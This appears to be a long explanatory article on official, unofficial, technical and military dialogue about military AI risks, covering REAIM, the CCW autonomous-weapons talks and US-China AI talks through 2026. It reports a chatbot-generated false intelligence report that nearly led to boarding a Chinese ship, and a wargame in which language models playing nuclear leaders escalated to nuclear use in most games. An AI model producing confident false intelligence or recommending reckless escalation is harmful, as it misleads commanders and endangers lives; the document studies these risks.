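# Multi-track dialogue on military AI risks: official, unofficial, technical and military channels

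## The formats of dialogue and the military AI risks they address

Military artificial intelligence (AI) covers all military uses of the technology, from sorting intercepted messages and recommending targets to steering drones and filling in supply forms. Rival governments fear each other's military AI as a weapon. They also share a fear that a faulty system on either side could start a fight neither wanted, which gives them a common concern to discuss. In a 2021 position paper, China's government listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers of military AI. According to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defence and strategy, China and the United States presumably both want to win the AI race, but neither would want AI to trigger an accidental war.

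Dialogue is "multi-track" when several formats run side by side, with different rules about who attends and what participants can promise. Some are held between diplomats, others between retired generals, professors, engineers or serving officers. The newest official format is the SI Dialogue, the US name for the talks on advanced AI that the US and Chinese governments announced in September 2026.

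### Where the tracks come from

The word "track" entered diplomacy in 1981, in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article that Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, wrote with William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Montville called official diplomacy between governments track one and unofficial contact between people on opposite sides of a conflict track two. The article argued on psychological grounds that leaders have to posture and keep the threat of force in view because the public at home expects it. Private citizens in a workshop are freer of that pressure, so they can get to know one another, hear how the other side sees the conflict and sketch solutions. Montville thought that the two tracks needed each other and that track two could not replace official diplomacy.

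The Oslo process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization is the best-known example of unofficial and official dialogue working in sequence. It began as the unofficial initiative of a Norwegian scholar, and officials had taken it over by the time the parties concluded the accords in 1993. Foreign ministries have not always welcomed track two work. When John McDonald and Diane Bendahmane compiled a book in 1986 that urged the US government to support it, the State Department refused for eighteen months to print the book. McDonald and Louise Diamond later expanded the list of tracks to nine, including commerce, religion and funding, and their 1996 book established the term "multi-track diplomacy".

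People who work on weapons use a shorter list of tracks. Track 1 now means talks between officials who speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 means talks between people outside government, often former officials, officers and scholars, who cannot commit a government. Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts. The officials usually attend "in a personal capacity", which lets a serving diplomat try out an idea without making an offer, even though everyone in the room knows where she works. This works only if nobody quotes her afterwards, so these meetings generally follow a rule of non-attribution, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it.

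Two more formats have no track number of their own. A technical consultation is a meeting of scientists, engineers or testers on a defined technical question that matters for policy, such as how to measure the error rate of a target-recognition system. Governments or universities can convene one. A military-to-military channel is direct contact between armed forces, such as a call between defence ministers or a working group of ship and aircraft operators. It is formally part of Track 1, since serving officers are officials, but it has its own row below because officers command the ships and aircraft most likely to collide. They can also agree how a pilot should behave near a foreign vessel while their governments still disagree about whose waters the vessel is in.

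| Format | Who attends | What they can commit to | Confidentiality | What it produces | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Diplomats and other officials on instructions | Government policy, within those instructions | Closed talks, public summaries that each side writes | Agreements, joint statements, official channels | Prepared positions and little candour; governments suspend it in disputes |
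| Track 1.5 | Officials in a personal capacity, with outside experts | Nothing formal; officials can report back | Non-attribution | Early reactions to ideas, draft wording | Officials retreat to official lines, or stay away |
| Track 2 | Former officials, retired officers, scholars | Nothing | Non-attribution, often with a published paper | Proposals, shared vocabulary, personal contacts | Results may reach nobody who decides |
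| Technical consultation | Scientists, engineers, testers | Technical findings, not policy | Secrecy laws and export controls limit what anyone can show | Definitions, test methods, joint assessments | The best evidence is secret, and politics can capture the question |
| Military-to-military channel | Defence ministers, commanders, operators | Conduct of their own forces, within political limits | Closed; some procedures become public | Operating rules, points of contact, warnings | Political leaders often cut it to signal displeasure |

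Participants with the authority to commit their governments can speak less candidly than those without it. An official has to weigh every sentence because it could bind a government, while a retired admiral can speculate freely.

### What can go wrong

Much of the recent trouble with military AI has involved decision-support systems rather than robots firing on their own. These systems analyse data and recommend identifications, targets or courses of action to a human commander.

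The simplest failure is misidentification, such as when software labels a fishing boat as a missile boat or a school as a barracks. Soldiers made such errors long before computers, but a language model can present the wrong label in fluent, confident prose. Engineers call an invented or unsupported output of this kind a hallucination. Overreliance makes the problem worse, because a person who has seen the system give a hundred good answers stops checking the next one and passes it along without supervising the system.

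Speed is a separate problem. If software cuts the time from detection to strike to a few minutes, a commander can approve a recommendation before having time to judge it, and an opponent with similar software feels pressure to move first. Manipulated data can make a system give a wrong answer even when it works as designed. An adversary can plant false records, spoof a sensor or tamper with the system's training data.

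The remaining danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. If a software fault sends a drone across a border, the country below cannot tell from seeing the drone that the crossing was accidental. Better testing makes such accidents rarer, but when one happens, the drone's operator has to give the other side an explanation it is willing to believe.

### The false report of spring 2026

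One reported episode illustrates nearly all of this. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September), Lillis and Cohen (2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

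Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine information from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated as regular intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the error. They called off the operation.

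The formatting step deserves more attention than it has had. A raw chatbot answer is recognizable as one, but putting it in the standard layout makes it look as if a trained analyst has checked it.

Every account of the incident relies on CNN's reporting, which used anonymous sources. Four of them said that the military moved to intercept the ship, while the details about the boarding party and the airborne aircraft come from two. The headline phrase, that the report "almost started a war", is one person's opinion. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* attributes it to the same source who called the intelligence "entirely false", while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two phrases to different sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial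 product or a government tool.

Nobody has confirmed the episode on the record. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and a Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, demanded investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. All three hold senior posts on committees that deal with intelligence or defence, so they may know more than they can say. But their letter cites "a public report" and refers to "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence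 highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* repeats CNN's report without adding any Chinese confirmation.

Some retellings are less cautious than the original account. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* kept an "if true", but the analysis in War on the Rocks presents the near-war as fact. A fair reading is that the false report and the aborted boarding are credible but unproven, since several people with access described them, and that the war is a guess about what would have followed.

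If the account is right, the software misidentified the cargo, the analyst and then the readers relied on it too much, and speed contributed to the error. Intelligence officials told CNN, according to The Indian Express, that the rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to produce and share reports faster. One source said that similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. No one has suggested that anybody manipulated the data, but an adversary could easily feed false information to a tool that combines public records with secret intercepts, because anyone can post a false shipping record.

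The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at all classification levels. CNN's sources said that no single standard governs how they check the models' output.

An American check caught this error late, and the remedies that would have caught it sooner are also American, not talks with Beijing. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made much the same point to Global Times when he recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. Dialogue would have mattered in the hours after a boarding. China would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war, and could not have told whether a chatbot's mistake or a decision by the president had put them there. An explanation through a channel that both sides already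 used might have been believable. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in the same article for mechanisms that keep technical failures from growing into security crises, and added that they need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

Another case from the Iran war shows how speed affects the checking of targets. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, or about one every minute and a half. One strike hit a school. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used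 AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites LA Times reporting, it remains unclear whether anyone started an optional vetting process that might have caught the mistake. It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to the software and how much to an outdated database, though the distinction would hardly matter to a rival government, which would see only the strike.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

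In both cases, a machine got the facts wrong. A model can also recommend something reckless when its facts are right, and researchers have used wargames to test for this.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published one such experiment in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states. The scenarios included border disputes, competition for scarce resources and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic protest and conventional force, to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

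In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Attacks with strategic weapons on the opponent's homeland were rare but did occur. No model chose to concede or surrender, however badly it was losing; at most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. In 86% of the games, at least one action was more violent than the model had intended in its reasoning, and the opponent had to respond to that unintended escalation.

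Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. Payne wrote the scenarios and the ladder, and the models might have played differently with other options. He ran no matching games with human players, so there is no human baseline for the 95%. Most important, the models played heads of state, whereas armed forces that use language models today have them summarise, advise and draft, and people decide what to do next. The experiment did not measure how often a human commander would follow a model's advice.

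The result is decent evidence that militaries should test a model's willingness to escalate before asking it for courses of action, though it is poor evidence of how likely a nuclear war is. War on the Rocks cites research in which some models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. If American and Chinese models share this tendency, engineers from both countries could discuss it as a shared problem without either side conceding that its own systems are the dangerous ones.

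### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Arms control limits weapons, for example through a treaty that caps the number of missiles or bans a class of them, usually with some form of verification to detect cheating. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes military activity more transparent or predictable without limiting weapons. Examples include advance notice of an exercise, a hotline, and a shared rule for warships that meet at sea. For AI, arms control could mean a cap on armed autonomous drones, with inspectors to count them, while a confidence-building measure could be a promise to notify a neighbouring country when one of those drones has strayed across the border.

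Most proposals on military AI are voluntary and meant to build transparency, including the plans that the United States and China announced in September 2026. According to the analysis in War on the Rocks, the proposed talks and communication channel would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

Limits on military AI are hard to negotiate partly because of the political climate. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and with China as a third major nuclear power, states have little interest in new limits of any kind. The technology is a harder obstacle. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show which software a drone is running. The same airframe can carry a cautious or an aggressive version of the AI, and an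 update can swap them an hour after inspectors leave. To prove compliance, a state would have to reveal its code, which would show a rival what the system can do and how to fool it. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so a limit strict enough to constrain an army would restrict hospitals and banks too. Since nobody yet knows how large the military advantage will be, no great power wants to give it up in advance.

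These objections are stronger against broad limits on AI than against a narrow rule about a single use. In 2024, the United States and China both endorsed a pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The pledge restrains conduct like arms control does, but neither side can check that the other is keeping it. In practice, it works as a confidence-building measure because it lets each side know what to expect from the other.

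States can abandon voluntary measures with few consequences, and diplomats can come to treat the negotiation as the achievement and lose sight of the military problem it was meant to address. War on the Rocks argues that even a failed measure can be useful, because a state's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as early warning. The magazine's example of a broken measure is less encouraging. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, Russia was supposed to share information about its armed forces. It announced that it would stop in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

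## Choosing the forum: two governments, a small group or many states

Organizers of talks between rival states on military AI must first decide how many states to invite. Two governments can discuss a specific worry, such as how each would react if the other's drone strayed over a particular stretch of sea, without other states hearing what they admit. They can also agree a text as soon as both governments approve it. But the talks then depend on one relationship. According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the most recent Chinese-American meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and China declined to continue because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

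A forum open to all states produces results that more of them will accept, since countries that will buy military AI systems or come under fire from them have had a say. But it is slow, and diplomats speaking before a hundred delegations usually read out prepared positions. Groups of three to five states are quicker and can discuss dangers that no two states control on their own. But their members represent only themselves, and allies left out tend to suspect a deal at their expense.

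Wide attendance matters less when the states with the most capable systems stay away or refuse to sign, and in 2026 the United States did both. It had endorsed the texts of the first two global summits on military AI but declined to endorse the third. It skipped a United Nations meeting on the subject in June, and in November it and Russia resisted treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. That autumn, the United States also agreed to the SI Dialogue with China and joined a declaration with China and Russia.

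### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, cover all military uses of AI, from targeting to logistics. Ministers and military officers attend alongside companies, universities and campaign groups, and at the end governments decide whether to endorse a non-binding text. Hosts and news agencies gave the counts below around the time of each summit.

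| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | A set of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 attending | Declined | Declined |

Russia has endorsed none of the three. The Dutch government did not invite it to the meeting in The Hague, which took place a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

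The texts became more specific over time, which may explain part of the drop in endorsements in 2026. At The Hague, governments mostly acknowledged that the subject was urgent, while the A Coruña principles covered topics like testing, training and chains of command. But the Seoul text was more detailed than the one before it and drew about as many endorsements, even without China. The change of government in Washington, and the strain it put on relations with European allies, probably explains more of the drop.

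In Seoul, China did not endorse the Blueprint, which included a passage on keeping humans in control of actions critical to decisions about nuclear use. Two months later, China made its pledge on human control of nuclear use with the United States alone. The bilateral wording was narrower, so the forum was not the only difference. Still, a government that will not join a text drafted by American allies may accept much the same idea when it has negotiated the wording itself.

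Before the second and third summits, the organisers held regional consultations to hear from states with less influence over the drafting. In the first half of 2024, they held these in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online. Afina describes the 2025 round in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. She attended all five events for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN research body that ran the sessions. Asia-Pacific states met in Seoul in May, European and North American states in Geneva in June, and West Asian and Middle Eastern states in Islamabad later that month. African states met in Nairobi in August, and Latin American and Caribbean states in New York in December. The United States joined the Geneva session, eight months before it declined to endorse the text in A Coruña.

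Each event lasted one or two days and alternated between plenary sessions and small groups. Governments described how their armed forces use AI and what policies they have. They also explained why they had or had not endorsed the earlier texts, and what they wanted from the next summit. People from industry, universities, civil society and regional organisations also gave their views. UNIDIR adapted the agenda to each region. The Latin American meeting, for example, also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because these are the region's main security concerns.

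UNIDIR added a tabletop exercise based on a fictional scenario. Participants had to decide which assurances to demand before buying an electronic-warfare tool, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance craft and a decision-support system. They then discussed how to respond to an incident once such systems were in use. The exercise suits a mixed group, because a delegate whose country has no military AI can say little about doctrine but may soon have to buy such systems.

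The regions differed in their threats, laws and technical capacity, and Afina concludes that no single approach to responsible use suits them all. The regions agreed more than in 2024 on several concerns, including compliance with international law, the central role of industry, and the need to put principles into practice. Participants worried that armed groups would obtain AI-enabled weapons, and that AI could drive escalation involving nuclear-armed states. Many governments said they preferred to deliberate within the UN, and that REAIM should not duplicate or compete with the UN's work.

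Afina credits the consultations with helping to produce new national strategies and procurement practices. States did report such progress, but many governments were writing AI strategies anyway, and the evidence comes from participants in a process that UNIDIR itself ran. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, paid for the study. The findings are more reliable as evidence of governments' concerns than as evidence that the meetings changed their behaviour.

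The United States launched its own text at the 2023 summit in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which lists voluntary practices. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of their systems, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems against defined purposes, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

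The United States wrote the first draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy alone, then revised it with other governments before opening it for endorsement in November 2023. The revision dropped a passage on human control over nuclear use, which shows that even friendly states can find a single sentence hard to accept. Endorsing governments then set up working groups to compare practice, with officials doing most of the work and outside specialists contributing by invitation. A group like this can discuss details quickly because its members already trust one another, but for the same reason it does little to reduce the risk that two rivals will misread each other's AI systems.

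### The General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote and a resolution needs only a majority, so no single state can block it. Resolutions are not binding, however. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, brought military AI to the Assembly in 2024. That December, 159 states voted for a resolution that affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

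The secretary-general's report came out in June 2025, and in December the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which set up a consultation. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the consultation, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. It was the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. Governmental and academic experts explained how armed forces use the technology, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran. Delegates then considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information.

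They did not agree on any of these. Russia's representative opposed all binding measures. The United States did not attend, so no one from the armed force whose targeting system served as an example was there to explain how it worked or what had gone wrong with it. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months preparing options for the Assembly's autumn session.

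Outside organisations gained access more easily. Klare lists nongovernmental organisations as participants along with states, and some of them spoke. Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation, a nonprofit that works on international security, addressed the meeting on 16 June. In the policy brief that followed, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026), she argues that most states will never build advanced military AI and will buy or license it from a few companies. Those companies may keep access to the data and control the updates, so a government can depend on its supplier for a capability it believes is its own. She recommends shared guidance on questioning suppliers and agreed points of contact for reporting incidents.

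Her argument is the best case for a universal forum on this subject. A country that buys a targeting aid from abroad can misuse it against a neighbour without involving Washington or Beijing, and it takes no part in their talks. Including 190 governments would add little if the only danger were a clash between those two powers. Resolution 80/58 suits countries that buy such systems because, by Argüello's account, it covers a system's whole life, including its purchase, testing and retirement.

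### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the one multilateral forum that could produce a treaty, covers a much smaller subject. It is a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, for more than a decade. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the work to a 2013 decision to convene informal meetings of experts, held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations, many led by diplomats.

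The mandate of the talks on autonomous weapons does not cover failures like the one reported in spring 2026, because a chatbot that writes a false intelligence report is not a weapon. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these talks with those on military AI more broadly.

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so in practice any one party can block them. Japan and the United States were among the countries that stopped progress towards binding rules at the 2021 Review Conference, which is held about every five years (The Japan Times, 2021). The parties later gave the expert group three years to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and report to the Review Conference of November 2026 (quoted in Varella, 2025, *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*). This let delegations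 draft possible rules without first settling whether they would be binding.

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference launch negotiations. On the day the conference opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist.

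*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the week in detail. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words, and "consider and formulate" had been offered as a substitute for "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, and hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.

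Overnight, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They changed the protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to these words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed he had no instructions allowing him to accept any negotiations.

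Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. His headline blames Russia and the United States, but the objections he describes in the final hours are Russia's. He accuses the United States of weakening the text earlier in the week but does not report what it would have accepted at the end. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, also reports that campaigners blamed both countries for blocking stronger language and mainly Russia for the obstruction that week. American diplomats may have preferred to let Russia refuse the text.

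The outcome has some value. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold complains that Russia and the United States can now veto binding rules, but under consensus they could have done so even if the wording had stayed "negotiate". Treaty supporters did lose an agreed purpose to which they could have held the other parties when "negotiate" became "elaborate".

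Campaigners have long wanted to move the subject out of the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the CCW's lack of progress on its consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and common purpose, and threats to inclusivity. Governments that could not get a ban on anti-personnel mines in the CCW negotiated one outside it in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties took little more than a year or two to negotiate and changed the practice of many armies, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither.

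The General Assembly would be the other route. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such a vote commits a government to very little, so it would be rash to expect all 163 to join a treaty. But their support does show that a forum deciding by majority could start work at once, though probably without the countries whose weapons worry people most.

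The CCW's written rules give outsiders more access than they get in practice. UN agencies, the ICRC and nongovernmental organisations may attend as observers. The list of observers in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) does not mention companies, so their engineers would need another way in, such as a place on a national delegation. In 2023 Russia argued that observers should speak only when a meeting was in informal mode. A year later it refused to accept the rules of procedure unless they restricted observers, so the parties held their entire annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

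A willing chair can partly make up for this. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online consultation in January 2026 in which Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who led the expert group, took observers through his changes to the draft. Civil society groups could comment while the text was still open, which they could not do during the closed bargaining of the last night in November.

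### Small groups of nuclear powers

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have met as a group since 2009 to discuss doctrine, risk and their treaty obligations. They have made modest progress. A working group led by China produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. In January 2022, the month before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the five governments jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

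The five-power talks are the obvious place to complete the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made such a commitment in 2022 and China accepted a version of it in 2024, leaving Russia as the only one of the five that has not. A joint statement would not require inspectors or a new institution, but Russia would have to sign it with the United Kingdom and France while they arm Ukraine. Specialists do not take part in the talks in their own right, but governments consult them beforehand or brief them afterwards.

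The three largest nuclear powers met without the other two on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump held a summit in Shenzhen. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, the supply of refined petroleum, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated the sentence from 2022 and said that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue, named no one to lead it, and did not mention artificial intelligence anywhere in the declaration.

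AI apparently came up in Shenzhen only between Trump and Xi. Trump told NBC that they had discussed it and agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The leaders did not define which risks the promised nuclear dialogue would cover, so it could still take up AI in warning and command systems. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

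There are strong reasons for caution. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Neither of the two-way nuclear dialogues underlying it is working. Talks between Washington and Beijing have stalled, and the United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. More hopefully, Arms Control Today notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

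The summit also drew criticism from outside the group. European leaders met in Berlin the same day to support Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, compared Shenzhen to Yalta, the 1945 conference at which three leaders helped shape postwar Europe. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told The Korea Times that big powers were dictating while small ones suffered. An AI rule from the same three governments would meet the same suspicion, even if it were sensible. The declaration gives experts, companies and civil society no role in the promised dialogue, so for now they can contribute to it only through their own governments.

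### When each forum fits

Bilateral talks suit a danger that arises between two armed forces, especially when solving it means admitting to failures. If their ships and aircraft meet regularly, both crews need to know the same procedure, and a UN vote will not provide one. Both leaders must want the talks, and the subject must be narrow enough for officials to continue during a quarrel. If the relationship is likely to break down, the organiser should have a second venue ready from the start.

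A small group makes sense when a third state could undo what two states agree. AI in nuclear warning systems is such a case, because American planners have to consider Russian and Chinese missiles together. The group needs a named official in each capital and a date for the next meeting, neither of which the Shenzhen declaration provided. The group should also brief the states it leaves out, because they will otherwise learn of its work from the press.

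Large forums suit questions on which buyers and potential victims matter as much as producers, such as legal standards, procurement and the spread of weapons to armed groups. In these forums, the voting rule matters more than how many states take part. Seeking consensus justifies its delays if the goal is to win the great powers' consent and they have shown some willingness to give it. A majority vote or a separate treaty is better if the goal is to set a standard for the other states and let pressure build on those that stay out. For a first exchange of experience, a summit or regional consultation with no text to negotiate may lead participants to share more than either kind of negotiation would.

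Large meetings also give rivals an excuse to be in the same city. In 2026, while their formal arms control talks remained suspended, Chinese and American officials spoke quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings about US allegations of Chinese nuclear testing. The host of a conference on military AI can make such conversations easier by keeping a few small rooms free and leaving them off the programme.

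## Opening official talks: the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have opened official talks on AI twice. Diplomats and White House staff ran the first talks, in 2023 and 2024, and the only lasting result was one sentence about nuclear weapons. Trade negotiators have run the second since September 2026. There is little sign that officials in either set of talks spent much time on armed forces. The limited military commitments came out of meetings between the two presidents.

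### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The first attempt at official talks on AI came late in a slow repair of relations. A study of President Joe Biden's China strategy (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) describes two years of failed diplomacy with Beijing, followed by a recovery in which the governments restored channels of communication and their armed forces resumed contact. The study draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who have reason to describe the recovery favorably.

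Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting a channel for AI emergencies. The presidents approved a round of government talks for 2024 and left the details to officials.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's list of who came. Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, chaired for the United States. China also sent officials responsible for science, economic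 planning, industry and the internet, and the US Commerce Department attended. Neither country's defence ministry is on the list. The broad agenda covered the risks of AI, its global governance and "other issues of mutual concern".

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that people can no longer control. The Chinese side treated this as a largely theoretical worry and soon turned to US export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

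Part of the trouble was that the delegations had different technologies in mind. The leading American companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and the fear of losing control comes from that goal. Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI in factories, robots and online services. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials therefore found the American scenarios abstract, and that they see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The chip controls must have strengthened that suspicion, since the United States was already denying China hardware when it asked for restraint.

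Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the indifference was genuine. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China did not mean to fall behind. The Los Angeles Times reports that in earlier negotiations Beijing repeatedly pleaded that it was behind and won concessions. If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials needed more convincing examples of AI going wrong, which experts could have supplied before the meeting. If Remler is right, such examples would have changed little, because the Chinese side understood the danger and preferred to bargain over chips.

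Both men worked for the same administration. The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchanges in-depth, professional and constructive, but it also said China had expressed a "firm stance" on American restrictions, so both governments agree that chips came up. Only the Americans say that the Chinese dismissed their concerns. The ministry also repeated China's view that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its account mentions no agreement and no date for another round.

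In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders affirmed. The leaders' wording would still allow software to sort early-warning data or draft strike options, as long as a person made the decision.

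Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. The statement avoided the problems of the Geneva talks. It concerned a decision that neither leader wanted to hand to a machine, required no shared view of runaway AI, and took no chips or models away from anyone. For the same reasons, agreeing to it required little of either country, and it did not revive the Geneva talks.

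### The lapse in 2025 and the revival in Beijing

Sullivan says that he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they favoured a hands-off approach to AI and did not seem particularly interested. The talks lapsed when Biden left office, without a crisis or walkout. No next meeting was scheduled, so the new administration had nothing to cancel, and the officials who had run the American side were gone.

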